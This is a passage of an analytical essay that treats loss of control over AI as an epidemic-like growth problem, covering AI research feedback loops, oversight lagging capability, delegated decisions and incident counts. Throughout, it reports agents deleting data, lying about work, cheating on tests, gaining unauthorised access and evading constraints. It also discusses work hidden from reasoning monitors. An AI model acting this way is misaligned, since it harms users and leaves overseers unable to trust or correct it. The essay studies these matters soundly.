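- θ is the response of AI capability to efficiency.

More efficient training gives more capable AI, which finds further efficiency gains, so this loop has strength ηθ. Acceleration sustains itself when

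α + ηθ > 1.

If the sum is 0.8, doubling A raises the yearly gain by a factor of 2^0.8, or 1.74. The gain has grown less than A itself, so proportional growth slows. As long as α is below 1, the condition can also take the form

ηθ / (1 − α) > 1,

which closely matches Burtsev's. The numerator is the gain from better AI, and the denominator is the rate at which research gets harder.

Cunningham and colleagues estimate this ratio by multiplying three factors. The first is the return to research, which is the growth of efficiency divided by the growth of research effort. Efficiency and effort have both roughly tripled each year, so they set this factor at 1. The second is how much capability rises with efficiency. Multiplying training compute by e raises the Epoch index by about 6.5 points, and they assume that greater efficiency has the same effect. The third is how much research effort increases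 with each additional point on the index, which nobody has measured well. The product exceeds 1 only if this increase is more than 1 / 6.5, or about 15%.

The real figure so far seems to be lower. When Claude 3.7 Sonnet came out, studies had not clearly shown that AI made engineers more productive. More recently, Anthropic's staff reported a fourfold gain. Spread over the 16 points between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Opus 4.8, that gain is ln(4) / 16, or about 9% per point. Multiplying by 6.5 gives a loop strength of about 0.56, well below the threshold.

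Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold gain is very likely an overestimate. It also comes from employees' own impressions and measures only their labour, while research effort also includes computing power for experiments. However, 9% is an average over the whole period, and the recent value is probably higher. If staff had been 1.5 times as productive after the first 8 points and four times as productive after all 16, the later points would have added about 12% each.

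The return to research is just as uncertain. Published estimates of efficiency growth include one of about tenfold a year for the whole process of developing a model. If research effort still only tripled, the results would be:

| Yearly growth in efficiency | Loop strength if staff are twice as productive | Loop strength if staff are four times as productive |
|---|---|---|
| Threefold | 0.28 | 0.56 |
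| Tenfold | 0.59 | 1.18 |

One combination is already above the threshold. But research effort may now be growing much faster than threefold a year, which would lower the loop strength again. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used for internal AI coding had risen 100-fold in six months. The calibration is best read as weak evidence that the loop strength was below 1 in the period it covers, and it can't show how far below.

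### What the recent speed-up at Anthropic adds

In a more recent assessment of Anthropic, METR concludes that the company is probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, though METR would not be surprised by a factor near 1.3 or 3. METR guesses that AI caused about 80% of this acceleration.

R_AI could still be below 1 even with such a large contribution from AI. Suppose AI tools doubled the speed of research once and then never improved. Progress would be twice as fast for a while, then slow down as research got harder. Acceleration is self-sustaining only if each further improvement raises the pace again without additional staff or chips.

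Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, calculates that a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year if the acceleration compounds, which is still uncertain. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, reports that METR saw no bottlenecks or strongly diminishing returns that would stop further acceleration. This finding makes an R_AI above 1 more plausible, but outsiders can't check it properly because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR considered most informative, saying it could help other developers move faster.

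Bottlenecks may also appear only after a period of rapid progress. Cunningham and colleagues describe a case in which training depends on two processes and AI speeds up only one. If both use equal amounts of computing power, eliminating the computing power used by the first doubles overall efficiency, but AI can then improve efficiency no further. They expect AI to help most with work whose results are easy to check, so such spurts seem likely.

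### Estimates for fully automated research

Eth and Davidson (2025), in *Will AI R&D Automation cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, find self-sustaining acceleration more plausible. They estimate a 30% to 60% chance that, once AI can do all the work of AI research, progress would keep accelerating with a fixed stock of computer hardware if people do not intervene.

Their result depends on how many times AI software doubles in capability for each doubling of all the research effort so far. Call this number s. A further doubling of software then requires total research effort to grow by a factor of 2^(1/s), so each doubling takes 2^(1/s) times as much work as the one before. But the AI workforce has also doubled in capability, which halves the time needed. Each doubling therefore takes

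2^(1/s) / 2

times as long as the last. This factor is below 1 when s is above 1. If s is 3 and the first doubling takes a month, the next ones take 19 days, 12 days and just under 8 days. If s is 0.7, each takes 35% longer than the one before.

Eth and Davidson base their estimate of s on the history of several kinds of software. Their central estimate for image recognition was 1.4 (range 0.8 to 2.4). Estimates for other software ran from 0.8 for computer chess to 3.5 for programs that solve logic problems. They raised the range to about 1 to 4 because the data mostly cover efficiency and leave out new abilities and improvements made after training. They then lowered it to between 0.5 and 2 because past researchers had benefited from rapidly growing computing power and might have made much less progress without it.

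After that cut, the estimate is close to the value of 1 that Cunningham and colleagues use for the return to research. The two estimates differ more in how much of the research AI does. Eth and Davidson assume complete automation, so doubling AI software doubles the research workforce. With the loop strength of 0.56, doubling efficiency raises research effort by only about 48%, though this figure could approach 100% as companies automate more of the work. The two estimates are therefore compatible, and together they suggest that the loop could cross the threshold as automation advances, if fixed hardware doesn't reduce the return too much.

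Progress could be very fast even without crossing that threshold. With s at 0.7 and a first doubling in one month, software would become about 30 times as capable in the first year. Eth and Davidson consider this roughly comparable to the combined progress from software and hardware in 2025, but it would start from systems that can already do AI research on their own. The time needed to train new models may not slow progress much either. If the first training run took two months and each later one took 90% as long as the last, any number of runs would fit into 20 months.

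Eth and Davidson also point out that people may respond to the pace of AI progress. During the COVID-19 pandemic, many governments imposed restrictions when cases rose and relaxed them when cases fell, which held R near 1 for long periods. People could likewise slow AI research when progress seemed too fast and speed it up when it seemed too slow. But governments had case counts to guide them, while an R_AI just above 1 might produce no clear signal for years.

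### From capability to control

Even a well-measured R_AI above 1 would describe growth in capability, and people can keep control of increasingly capable systems. They would lose control only if the systems acted against their wishes and could get around the safeguards. Systems are more likely to be able to get around safeguards if their capability improves faster than oversight.

If AI capability grows at rate r_C and people's capacity to oversee it grows at rate r_O, the ratio of capability to oversight grows at r_C − r_O. Tests described in METR (2026) give some support for using a ratio. One model reviewed another's actions and had to notice when the other was secretly pursuing a second task, and detection accuracy depended on the two models' relative strength. Stronger models can also serve as monitors, so progress in AI can raise both sides of the ratio. METR's *Progress Report September-November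 2025* (2025) lists finding scaling laws for automated monitors as a goal. Such laws could help to estimate r_O.

Oversight can fall behind even if monitors improve as fast as the systems they watch. Suppose a company trusts a model as a monitor only after examining it for a year. At a doubling time of 3.6 months, the newest model's time horizon would be about ten times the monitor's. This ratio stays constant as long as the doubling time does. If the doubling time fell to 1.8 months and the examination still took a year, the ratio would grow to about 100. The formula is the same as for the backlog factor, 2^(L/D), with L as the time it takes to approve a monitor. We don't know how much detection would suffer, because time horizons on software tasks may be a poor measure of monitoring skill.

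AI may also improve more slowly at the work that oversight requires. For the November update, METR asked models to design new tests of AI systems, and its employees judged none of the resulting tests useful. Newsroom America reports that models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Companies can train models intensively on coding and mathematics because a program can check the answers, but answers that need judgement are much harder to check. Cunningham and colleagues think acceleration is more likely to be limited at first to easily checked tasks like coding and mathematics. AI could then get much better at improving AI while remaining poor at judging whether the result is safe.

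Some abilities reduce oversight more directly. Many monitors read the reasoning a model writes before it acts, so work it can do without written reasoning is harder to check. *Think Fast*, reported in *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, measured time horizons for models answering without it. GPT-5.5 reached about three minutes, and the time horizon had doubled roughly every year since 2019. That growth is much slower than in METR's main series, which again shows how much the growth rate depends on what people measure.

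The trend stopped holding within months. The researchers' median forecast was that models would pass seven minutes by 2028. In *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon*, they put the new model at probably 15 to 40 minutes, though the estimate is rough because it solved nearly all their tasks. Even 15 minutes would be more than two doublings above GPT-5.5. This series is more relevant to control than the general time horizon, because it tracks how much work a model could hide from a monitor that reads its written reasoning. However, a model that can leave out half an hour of work may still write all of it down.

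## The share of decisions delegated to AI

People can also lose control by giving it away. In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue that this could happen bit by bit as AI replaces people in the economy, culture and government, without a rebellion or a sudden jump in capability. The quantity to track over time would then be the delegated share, the fraction of a domain's decisions that AI makes or of its work that AI leads.

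Kulveit and colleagues argue that large institutions serve people partly because people vote, strike and choose what to buy. They put more weight on a less visible reason, which is that economies, cultures and states have always needed human work. When they wrote, workers' pay had stayed at around 60% of American GDP for over a century, and consumer spending at around 70%. A café sells coffee because its customers have money, and they have money mostly because someone needs their labour. Even brutal regimes depended on people, which limited how long they could neglect basic needs. A state that lived on taxes from AI profits would have much less reason to represent its citizens, even if every AI system did exactly what its designers intended.

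AI's share of spending decisions can grow without making anyone poorer at first. If AI systems direct 10% of an economy's spending, and that part grows by 20% a year while the part people direct grows by 2%, AI will direct half of the total after about 13.5 years. People will still direct more money every year. Kulveit and colleagues call this decline in people's share relative disempowerment, and note that strong economic growth could mask it. In a more extreme case, AI systems would outcompete people for land, energy and raw materials, and people would struggle to meet basic needs in a rich economy.

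### How delegation could feed on itself

Delegation counts as a growth variable only if it causes more delegation. Competition could have this effect. A firm that lets AI choose suppliers in minutes can undercut a rival whose managers take a week, so the rival delegates too. Loss of skills could also lead to more delegation. Once people expect AI to take over a task, they have less reason to learn it and employers have less reason to teach it, so delegation becomes the easier option, possibly before AI is good at the task. *What if AI systems weren't chatbots?* (2026) also links overreliance on chatbots to deskilling. Politics could increase delegation further, because companies that profit from replacing workers can spend the profits on influencing laws and public opinion.

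In a simple model, the share of tasks delegated to AI grows from a low level only if R is above 1. Suppose that each delegated task leads organisations to delegate 0.3 others a year while plenty of tasks remain undelegated, and that people take back 20% of delegated tasks a year. R is then 0.3 / 0.2 = 1.5, and the share levels off at 1 − 1/R, or one third. If people lose the skills they need to take tasks back, and the 20% falls to 10%, R rises to 3 and the share levels off at two thirds, even if delegating becomes no more attractive.

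*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of gradual scenarios, objects that these scenarios assume uninterrupted progress in AI. If progress stopped, competition would push firms to delegate only what existing systems do better or more cheaply than people, and the share of decisions delegated would probably level off. But people could keep losing skills in the work they had already handed over.

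### From exponential to logistic growth

A share can't pass 100%, so it can't grow exponentially for long. The usual alternative is the logistic curve, on which growth slows as less remains to convert. If s is the share,

ds/dt = rs(1 − s).

While s is small, 1 − s is close to 1 and the growth is almost exponential. The share rises fastest, in percentage points, when it is 50%, and more slowly after that. The odds, s / (1 − s), are the amount of delegated work per unit of work that people keep. A share of 50% has odds of 1, and a share of 90% has odds of 9. On a logistic curve the odds grow exponentially at the constant rate r throughout, so an analyst can estimate r from the slope of their logarithm over time.

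Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, published in September 2026, estimates that Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, under human supervision, up from under 1% in February. The estimate is based on ratings from Anthropic's own models.

Take 1% as the starting value. Exponential growth from 1% to 26% in six months means an r of ln(26) / 6, or 0.54 per month, and the share passes 100% about 2.5 months after August. On a logistic curve, the odds rise from 1/99 to 26/74, a factor of about 35, so r is 0.59 per month. The share then reaches 50% in about 1.8 months and 90% in about 5.5. Other curves pass through the same two points:

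| Curve | Months from August to 50% | Months from August to 90% | Share in November |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exponential | 1.2 | 2.3 | 133% (impossible) |
| Logistic, up to 100% | 1.8 | 5.5 | 67% |
| Logistic, up to 40% | never | never | 38% |
| Straight line | 5.8 | 15.4 | 39% |

The curve with a ceiling of 40% would apply if people kept the other 60% of the work. Two points are too few to choose between these curves, although common sense rules out the exponential one beyond October. A value for November would test the logistic curve with a ceiling of 100%, but it would not distinguish a straight line from growth that was about to stop. Anthropic does not appear to have published a later value by early December. The February share is also imprecise. If it was 0.1%, logistic growth would take only 3.3 months from August to reach 90%.

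The word "led" is a further problem because it turns a matter of degree into a yes or no, so a modest change in automation can produce a steep rise in the share. Epoch AI's *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* breaks AI research into more than sixty tasks and rates each from 0 to 5 on how far current AI automates it. Suppose an analyst counts tasks rated 4 or higher as AI-led, and a quarter of the tasks are rated 3 and the rest lower. If a new model raises that quarter to 4, the AI-led share rises from zero to 25%, but the average rating rises by only 0.25.

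Even a long series that followed a logistic curve perfectly would not prove that delegation causes more delegation. In METR's formula for time horizons, the odds that a model completes a task of a given length grow exponentially whenever the time horizon does. The share of such tasks that AI can do would then follow a logistic curve even if the only cause were companies releasing better models. The two causes are especially hard to separate at Anthropic, where the delegated work includes research that improves the models.

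Outsiders can't easily settle this with their own data. *When AI Builds AI*, a January 2026 report from CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, judged the existing evidence insufficient for measuring or forecasting the automation of AI research. It noted that nearly all of this evidence came from patchy, voluntary releases by companies. Anthropic now plans to let independent evaluators monitor its metrics from inside the company.

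### What other measures of delegation count

Claude wrote over 90% of Anthropic's code contributions in September 2026, according to the company's securities filing. A month earlier, by the company's own estimate, Claude led only 26% of its research and development. The share of code Claude wrote doesn't show who decided what the code should do. Reports of that share also differ. In mid-2026, The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* and The Decoder's *Anthropic says Claude now writes over 90% of its code* gave different figures, perhaps because they counted different things.

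The share of code written by AI can also overstate AI's contribution to useful work. In October 2025, a blog post from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, included a guess that engineers would be less than twice as productive even with AI writing 90% of the code, because AI makes it easy to produce code of little value. That guess may be out of date, but the reason still applies. The share is also close to its maximum. A rise from 90% to 99% looks small on a graph, but it multiplies the odds (the ratio of AI-written to human-written code) by 11 and cuts the human share to a tenth.

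Measuring AI's share of the work can obscure who makes the important decisions. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that agents can carry out well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still set the priorities, judge which results to pursue, and decide whether to scale up, pause or deploy a system. If those decisions take 1% of the hours, AI could do the other 99% while people still determine the direction of the research. A November follow-up from OpenAI also looks at how researchers divide their time, which could help show whether they use the hours they save to check the agents' work.

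Anthropic has tested judgement more directly, by asking whether Claude could pick a better next step than a human researcher at difficult points in real research sessions. The Next Web reports that Claude matched the human's judgement 51% of the time in November 2025 and 64% in April 2026. At that pace the odds double about every 6.5 months, compared with 1.2 months for the odds that Claude leads a piece of work. The comparison is rough, because each doubling time is calculated from two data points and Anthropic chose difficult moments for the test. But it suggests that the growth rate of delegated work would be a poor estimate of the growth rate of delegated judgement.

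Another measure is how long agents work without interruption. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) tracks the longest turns in Claude Code, the company's coding tool. The 99.9th percentile of turn length rose from under 25 minutes in late September 2025 to over 45 minutes in early January 2026, which implies a doubling time of less than four months. Only one turn in a thousand lasts that long, so the typical turn may have changed much less. A turn can also run long because the task was hard or the model was slow.

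The same study found that experienced users more often let Claude run without approving any action by hand. That rate doesn't measure how closely users check the agent's work, since one user might approve every action without reading it while another lets the agent run freely and checks the result carefully. The rate can also rise with experience without anyone becoming more trusting, if people who dislike supervising an agent are more likely to keep using it.

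Studies of real conversations come closer to everyday decisions. Three independent research groups examined roughly 250,000 conversations with Claude, and in more than half of them people delegated consequential tasks, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic's Claude Study Reveals Surprising Shift in How Humans Work With AI* (2026). The denominator is conversations with an AI, so it leaves out decisions people made without one. Delegating a consequential task also does not amount to disempowerment. Someone who asks for a draft contract may rewrite half of it or sign it unread, and the conversation might look the same in both cases.

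### Delegation that people can take back

A company that lets AI choose its suppliers has not lost control if a manager can review the choices, reverse them and do the job without AI at short notice. To relate the share of delegated decisions to loss of control, an analyst would need to know how long it takes people to take a task back, how much that costs, and how many people can still do the task.

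Delegation can become harder to reverse while the delegated share stays constant. Suppose that a firm hands all its logistics planning to AI, moves its 20 planners to other jobs and trains no new ones. If 15% of those remaining leave each year, about nine are left after five years and four after ten, and those four are badly out of practice. The delegated share stays at 100% throughout, so an analyst who tracked only the share would see a single jump at the start, when the firm could still have reversed the change within days.

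The time needed to take a task back from AI should be compared with how quickly harm could occur. If the firm needs three months to rebuild its planning team and a serious fault would ruin it in a week, the right to switch the system off does little to protect it. The cost of taking the task back includes business lost to rivals that keep using AI, so competition can discourage firms from reversing delegation as well as push them into it. The difficulty also depends on what other firms have done. One firm can hire planners from its competitors, but if the whole industry delegated planning a decade ago, there may be nobody to hire.

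A better stock would be the fraction of all work that people have delegated and could not take back in time. If a hospital delegates 60% of its scheduling and could resume 95% of that within a day, this fraction is 3%. If a bank delegates 20% of its lending decisions and could resume none of them, the fraction is 20%. The hospital would seem to have given up three times as much control as the bank if we measured only the delegated share.

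The usage measures above don't cover any of this. Anthropic's September publication comes closest, because one of its three measurements is of how well people can oversee and intervene in what agents do on the company's systems. That bears on whether people can stop an agent, but not on whether they could do its work afterwards. The Next Web reported in June that human code review had become the bottleneck at Anthropic. According to the company's filing, the daily code contributed per engineer is over 45 times the 2024 level, an increase no engineer can match in reading without taking less care.

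Organisations could collect the missing data with drills. A team would do a delegated task without AI for a day and record how long the switch took, what it cost and how many mistakes people made. Repeating the drill every year would show whether the ability to take the task back was declining, and how fast.

### How far institutions set the pace

Delegation may also spread much more slowly than AI improves. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, expect AI capabilities to keep improving quickly and consider the technology transformative. But they argue that how fast people and organisations change will limit AI's effects on society more than its capabilities will. For example, AI may find new drugs much faster, but clinical trials still take years.

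Most organisations cannot delegate decisions to AI as soon as a model is capable of making them. Before a hospital lets AI decide on treatments, for example, it has to settle who is responsible for mistakes, reorganise the work, persuade its staff and satisfy regulators and insurers. Doubling a model's capability does not halve the time this takes. *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay that Narayanan and Kapoor published with the Knight First Amendment Institute in 2025, argues that adoption in safety-critical fields lags decades behind invention. Cunningham and colleagues similarly argue that slow adoption or regulation may keep people working in AI research even when AI can match them at the same cost.

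If this is right, Anthropic's 26% comes from a setting unusually favourable to delegation. The company's staff build the tool they use, can check much of its output by running it, and don't need a regulator's permission to rely on it. We could infer very little about courts or hospitals from a growth rate measured there. The share might also level off early, because much of the remaining work is open-ended. When Kapoor and colleagues had frontier agents conduct open-ended AI research, expert reviewers unambiguously rejected the resulting papers.

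The growth rate of the delegated share, r, would then depend on liability rules, professional standards and managers' decisions rather than on anything intrinsic to delegation. People can change all three, and a low r would give them time to find out which tasks they could still take back from AI.

Kulveit and colleagues give a reason to doubt that institutions can keep delegation to this pace. Firms that insist on strict human oversight may lose to firms that don't, so an industry could change as slow organisations fail, even if none of them reforms. Delegation can also happen faster than an organisation's rules allow. Employees already use AI tools without approval, and a manager who approves every AI recommendation without reading it has in practice delegated the decision. The institutional view is therefore most convincing where the law controls who may decide, as in medicine, and least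 convincing inside AI companies, where delegation most directly affects people's ability to control AI.

Slow delegation can be as hard to reverse as fast delegation. Factories took decades to switch from steam to electricity, and by the end hardly any could have switched back.

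## Counts of loss-of-control incidents

When an AI agent deletes the wrong files or lies about finishing a job, its user sometimes posts a screenshot online. Monthly counts of these posts form a curve that looks much like an epidemic's case counts. The Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a London think tank, produces the best-known count through its Loss of Control Observatory, with funding from the UK government's AI Security Institute.

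*Scheming in the wild* (Shaffer Shane, Mylius and Hobbs, 2026) identified 698 incidents between 12 October 2025 and 12 March 2026. Monthly incidents rose 4.9-fold from the first month to the last, while posts discussing scheming rose only 1.7-fold. The News International's *AI loss of control incidents hit record high as researchers warn* (2026) reports that the observatory then counted more than 300 incidents in July, almost double the number in June.

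### From a post on X to an incident

The observatory looks for signs of scheming, which combines misaligned action with concealment, but either one is enough for an incident. An agent that openly deletes files against instructions counts, and so does one that pretends to have run a test. The method has four steps:

1. Software searches X for posts that mention AI together with a word linked to scheming, such as "bypass", or an expression of shock. The post must also contain an image or a link to a shared chat. This produced about 3.4 million posts.
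2. A cheap language model discards posts that are clearly irrelevant, which left 183,420.
3. Claude Opus 4.6 reads each remaining post and scores the evidence from 0 to 9. A score of 5 requires a transcript or screenshot for which misalignment or concealment is a likelier explanation than an ordinary error. Only 895 posts scored 5 or more.
4. Software merges posts about the same event, and the researchers review the larger groups individually. This left 698 incidents. A single event, in which an agent deleted a user's emails, accounted for 112 posts.

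To check the scoring, two experts rated 52 posts. Claude's agreement with their joint verdict was 0.77, where 1 is perfect, and the experts' agreement with each other was 0.70. So Claude scores about as reliably as a person, at least on a small sample that the researchers picked. But so few posts qualify that even a tiny error rate matters. If Claude wrongly gave a 5 to one post in a thousand, about 183 of the 895 would be false alarms.

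The total also depends heavily on the cut-off. Of the 698 incidents, 516 scored exactly 5, so a cut-off of 6 would have left 182.

### A doubling time that did not last

There were 65 incidents in the first 32 days of the study and 319 in the last 32 days, a window that began 120 days after the first. The growth rate is ln(319/65) / 120, or 0.013 per day, which gives a doubling time of about 52 days. A regression on all the daily counts gives a similar rate, 47% a month.

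Daily News' *UK Report Reveals Sharp Rise in AI Loss of Control Incidents* gives more exact later figures: 306 incidents in July, up 93.67% from June, and 1,664 in total. The increase implies 158 incidents in June. The total also allows a rough estimate for the spring, although it is unclear whether the count starts in October 2025 or January 2026.

| Period | Incidents | Incidents per day |
|---|---|---|
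| 12 October to 12 November 2025 | 65 | 2.0 |
| 13 November to 8 February | 314 | 3.6 |
| 9 February to 12 March | 319 | 10.0 |
| 13 March to 31 May | roughly 500 to 740 | 6 to 9 |
| June | 158 | 5.3 |
| July | 306 | 9.9 |

July had no more incidents than the last window in the paper, which had 319 spread over parts of February and March. July may therefore still have been a record for a calendar month, as the headline suggests. But if the count had kept growing as it did in the paper, July would have had about 2,000 incidents.

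The doubling time therefore depends almost entirely on which months an analyst compares. It is 52 days in the paper's data and about a month between June and July, but comparing February and March with July shows no growth. The accounts of the July figure mention no change of method, though a stricter filter could have produced the lower counts after March. Only the full daily series, scored the same way throughout, could rule this out. The observatory does not appear to have published a figure for any month after July by early December.

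### How the count can rise while agents behave the same

The number of incidents that the observatory finds is a product of four quantities:

C = N × p × w × d

Here N is the number of tasks people give to AI agents, p is the chance of an incident per task, w is the share of incidents that someone posts on X, and d is the share of those posts that the observatory detects. When quantities multiply, their growth rates add, so the growth rate of C is the sum of the growth rates of N, p, w and d, and only p describes how the agents behave.

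Suppose people give agents 10 million tasks in a month and one task in 10,000 ends in an incident, for a total of 1,000 incidents. If users post about a tenth of these and the observatory detects every post, it counts 100. If the number of tasks doubles, the count rises to 200, although each task is as safe as before. The count also doubles if the number of tasks quadruples while the chance of an incident per task halves, even though the agents have become safer.

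Usage was almost certainly growing during the study. OpenClaw, the open-source agent platform, appeared in November 2025, and several companies released models designed for longer independent work. *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models* (Matias and Zhang, 2026) reports that by early 2026, people had deployed and downloaded hundreds of thousands of AI agent tools, about half of them designed for unconstrained environments. Nobody has published the number of tasks these agents did each month, so we can't tell how much of the 4.9-fold rise came from growth in usage.

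Users' willingness to post can also change quickly. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on its systems on 16 July, and the Center for AI Safety's newsletter *AISN #78* then covered it. Users who read about the attack may have watched their own agents more closely and posted more of what they saw. Over a longer period, users could post less as they stop reporting behaviour they have come to expect.

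Epidemiologists face a similar problem when testing expands. If 1,000 tests a day find 50 infections, and 2,000 tests a day of similar people later find 100, the case count has doubled, but 5% of tests were positive both times, so the epidemic has probably not grown.

Shaffer Shane and colleagues make a similar correction. They divide incidents by the number of posts that passed the first screening, and this share rose from 0.21% to 0.61%. In a regression that controls for the volume of discussion, the growth rate falls from 0.013 to 0.008 per day, so the doubling time lengthens to about 87 days. This is good evidence that the rise was not due only to more discussion of AI.

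The rise in incidents per post is much weaker evidence that agents were behaving worse. Medical tests also record negative results, but few people post a screenshot of an agent that did what they asked. If the use of agents had grown fivefold and the volume of discussion 1.7-fold, incidents per post would have roughly tripled with no change in p. Shaffer Shane and colleagues acknowledge that they lack a denominator and that wider use could explain the rise.

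The share of incidents that the observatory detects, d, can also depend on how many there are. The software merges reports that involve the same product and the same type of action within 60 days if their wording is at least slightly similar. For example, it merged six separate cases of Claude deleting users' data, which the researchers had to split up. They reviewed only groups of three or more posts, so they would have missed wrongly merged pairs. As incidents become more common, more unrelated pairs will fall within 60 days of each other, so the count could increasingly understate the total.

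Even a perfect count of incidents would have no reproduction number. An agent that deletes a user's photographs does not make other agents more likely to delete files, unless the agents exchange text. If half of June's incidents had never happened, July's count would probably have been about the same. The count could still reflect some other quantity that drives its own growth, but the count alone can't identify that quantity.

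### Company disclosures and other databases

AI companies see far more of what their agents do than users of X do, but their disclosures in 2026 are even harder to turn into a time series. After the attack on Hugging Face, Anthropic disclosed that its system had gained unauthorised access to three organisations, and Meta announced that one of its agents had broken into servers through a third-party service. Matias and Zhang note that developers found several such incidents only after the first became public. The cluster of announcements in the summer therefore partly reflects when companies searched their records, and the incidents may have happened earlier.

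Incident totals can differ by a factor of thousands depending on what a company chooses to count. Blake (2026) reports in *AI Misalignment Incidents OpenAI Disclosed Include* that OpenAI disclosed six misalignment incidents in September. In one, a research model wrote instructions into its own notes to get around its constraints. A week later, Parekh (2026) cited in *AI* an Axios report that OpenAI and Anthropic were examining tens of thousands of episodes. Plotting both numbers on one graph would falsely suggest rapid growth, because the six are a selection of notable cases and the larger number counts records that investigators still had to sort.

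METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* is openly selective. It includes 18 incidents from METR's own tests of AI systems, which METR chose as the most interesting from a quick review of cheating. METR had found more than 100 successful attempts to cheat. The collection helps researchers understand what agents can do, but the number of incidents in it depends on which ones METR chose to include.

Databases that rely on the news cover more kinds of AI harm but miss most minor incidents. *AI Incident Roundup* (Atherton, 2026) reports that the AI Incident Database, a public archive, added 148 entries from May to July 2026. That is about 49 a month for all kinds of AI harm, compared with the observatory's 306 in July alone. The database's overall trend also has little to do with loss of control. According to MIT, which classifies the entries by cause and type of harm, systems that generate video,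 voices or images now account for about half of them, so a surge in deepfake fraud would raise the total even if every AI agent obeyed its user.

The OECD, an intergovernmental organisation, has a monitor that groups news articles about the same event. It filed the observatory's announcement as a single incident, titled *Record Surge in AI Loss of Control Incidents Raises Safety Concerns*, so more than 300 cases in one dataset became one case in another. The choice of denominator can also reverse a trend. According to the OECD's *AIM*, AI incidents seem to be getting more media attention but have fallen as a share of all AI news. That share doesn't measure safety either, because it also falls when journalists write more about other AI topics, such as company profits.

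### Severity and the word "rogue"

The observatory's total gives every incident the same weight. The News International's *AI 'loss of control' cases nearly double in a month* (2026) describes one case in which an OpenClaw agent bumped another gym member off a waiting list to get its user a place in a morning class. In another, a coding agent at Amazon's cloud business decided to delete and recreate a system, which caused a 13-hour outage. Most of the harm in the paper's data was minor or easy to undo.

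The Institute for Security and Technology's *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening* treats the attack on Hugging Face as evidence that the think tank's warning signs are now appearing in practice. The institute's warning levels take some account of severity, but they are ranks, so they can't measure growth. For example, Tkeshelashvili and colleagues define Level 2 by isolated incidents in real use, or by several research findings that point to the same warning sign. The number of incidents could double several times without changing the level, and a single grave incident could raise it immediately.

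Some commentators also object that news reports often call these systems "rogue", which suggests that an AI has developed its own aims and turned against its users. In *Has AI Gone Rogue?*, the computer scientist Newport instead describes the July attack as an attempt to ace a cybersecurity test. The system used forbidden means to pursue the goal it had been given. Many of the observatory's cases may have even simpler explanations. Shaffer Shane and colleagues concede that agents that misunderstood their instructions could have caused the most harmful ones, including the deleted databases and the cloud outage.

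The objection is a good reason to drop the word, but not to ignore the incidents. An agent that keeps deleting emails while its owner types "STOP" is briefly out of control, whatever the cause. The cause matters more for forecasting. Better models should misunderstand less, but they may also be more capable of deliberate deception. If 90 of 100 incidents are misunderstandings and 10 are deliberate, and a year later there are 50 of each, deliberate incidents have grown fivefold while the total has stayed the same.

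### What a usable series would need

The most important missing number is a denominator, such as the number of tasks that agents carry out each month. AI companies could supply it for their own products. They could also avoid relying on self-selected reports by checking a random sample of tasks, as health authorities test random households during an epidemic. If a company checked 100,000 tasks a month and incidents in the sample rose from 40 to 80, the rate would have doubled from 0.04% to 0.08%, however much usage had grown.

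The detection method also has to stay fixed, which is difficult because the products and the models that score the evidence keep changing. The observatory's search terms already include names such as OpenClaw, which did not yet exist at the start of its data. A practical solution is to run the old and new methods side by side for a few months after each change, then adjust the earlier figures. If the observatory kept the original posts, it could also rescore them all with the new model, much as EleutherAI proposes to re-test old models.

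Severity weights are harder to choose. The paper's scoring instructions include a harm scale from 0, for no adverse consequences, to 6, for a global and irrecoverable catastrophe, but these are ranks, so adding them up wouldn't give a meaningful total. Weighting each incident by the hours needed to repair the damage would give a real unit, but rare events would dominate the series. If a month had 300 incidents that took two hours each to fix, one more that took 5,000 hours would raise the month's total from 600 hours to 5,600. Separate counts for minor, moderate and severe incidents would be more stable and would show whether the mix was changing.

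The share of incidents that are severe is informative even when total use is unknown, because wider use should raise minor and severe incidents in the same proportion. The observatory's researchers reported in August that a growing share of incidents showed more severe signs of deception. If this finding holds up, it is better evidence of a change in AI behaviour than the doubling of the total, unless users have grown tired of posting minor incidents.

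Company data would still leave out open-weight models that people run on their own machines, where no company records the tasks. A user's screenshot may remain the best evidence of an incident with these models. Matias and Zhang cite their spread as a reason for independent incident reporting.

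## Whether one number could stand for loss of control

None of the six candidates passes all five tests, and they fail in different places:

| Candidate | Can people count it? | Does it cause its own growth? | Does it have a threshold? | Can anyone estimate the rate early? | Does more of it mean less control? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-copying AI systems | Yes, after close inspection | Yes | Yes | Not yet, because the loss rate is unknown | Yes |
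| Unsafe behaviour spreading between agents | Yes, given a clear definition of a case | Yes | Yes | Not yet, because contact and recovery rates are unknown | Yes, if a case is a session that acts unsafely |
| Uncooperative share | Only the part that audits detect | Partly, in laboratory tests | Yes, in one model | No | Yes |
| Capability and AI research | Yes, but the scale is arbitrary | To an unknown degree | Only for the research loop | Yes for time horizons, no for the loop | Only if oversight grows more slowly |
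| Delegated share | Yes, but definitions vary | Plausibly | Yes, in a simple model | Only roughly, from a few values | Only if people can't take the work back |
| Reported incidents | Yes, with some judgement | No | No | Yes, but the rate is unstable | Weakly |

The candidates with a clear threshold, self-copying systems and unsafe plans, lack measured parameters. More cases of either clearly mean less control, but nobody knows how quickly copies would disappear or how often agents read each other's text. Time horizons and incident counts have the longest records but no threshold, and both can rise while people keep as much control as before.

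This pattern is partly due to timing. Nobody can measure how fast defenders remove rogue copies from the internet before such copies exist, just as nobody can measure the R of a new virus before its first outbreak. Some of the gaps may therefore close, but other objections would remain even with perfect data.

### Control as a relation

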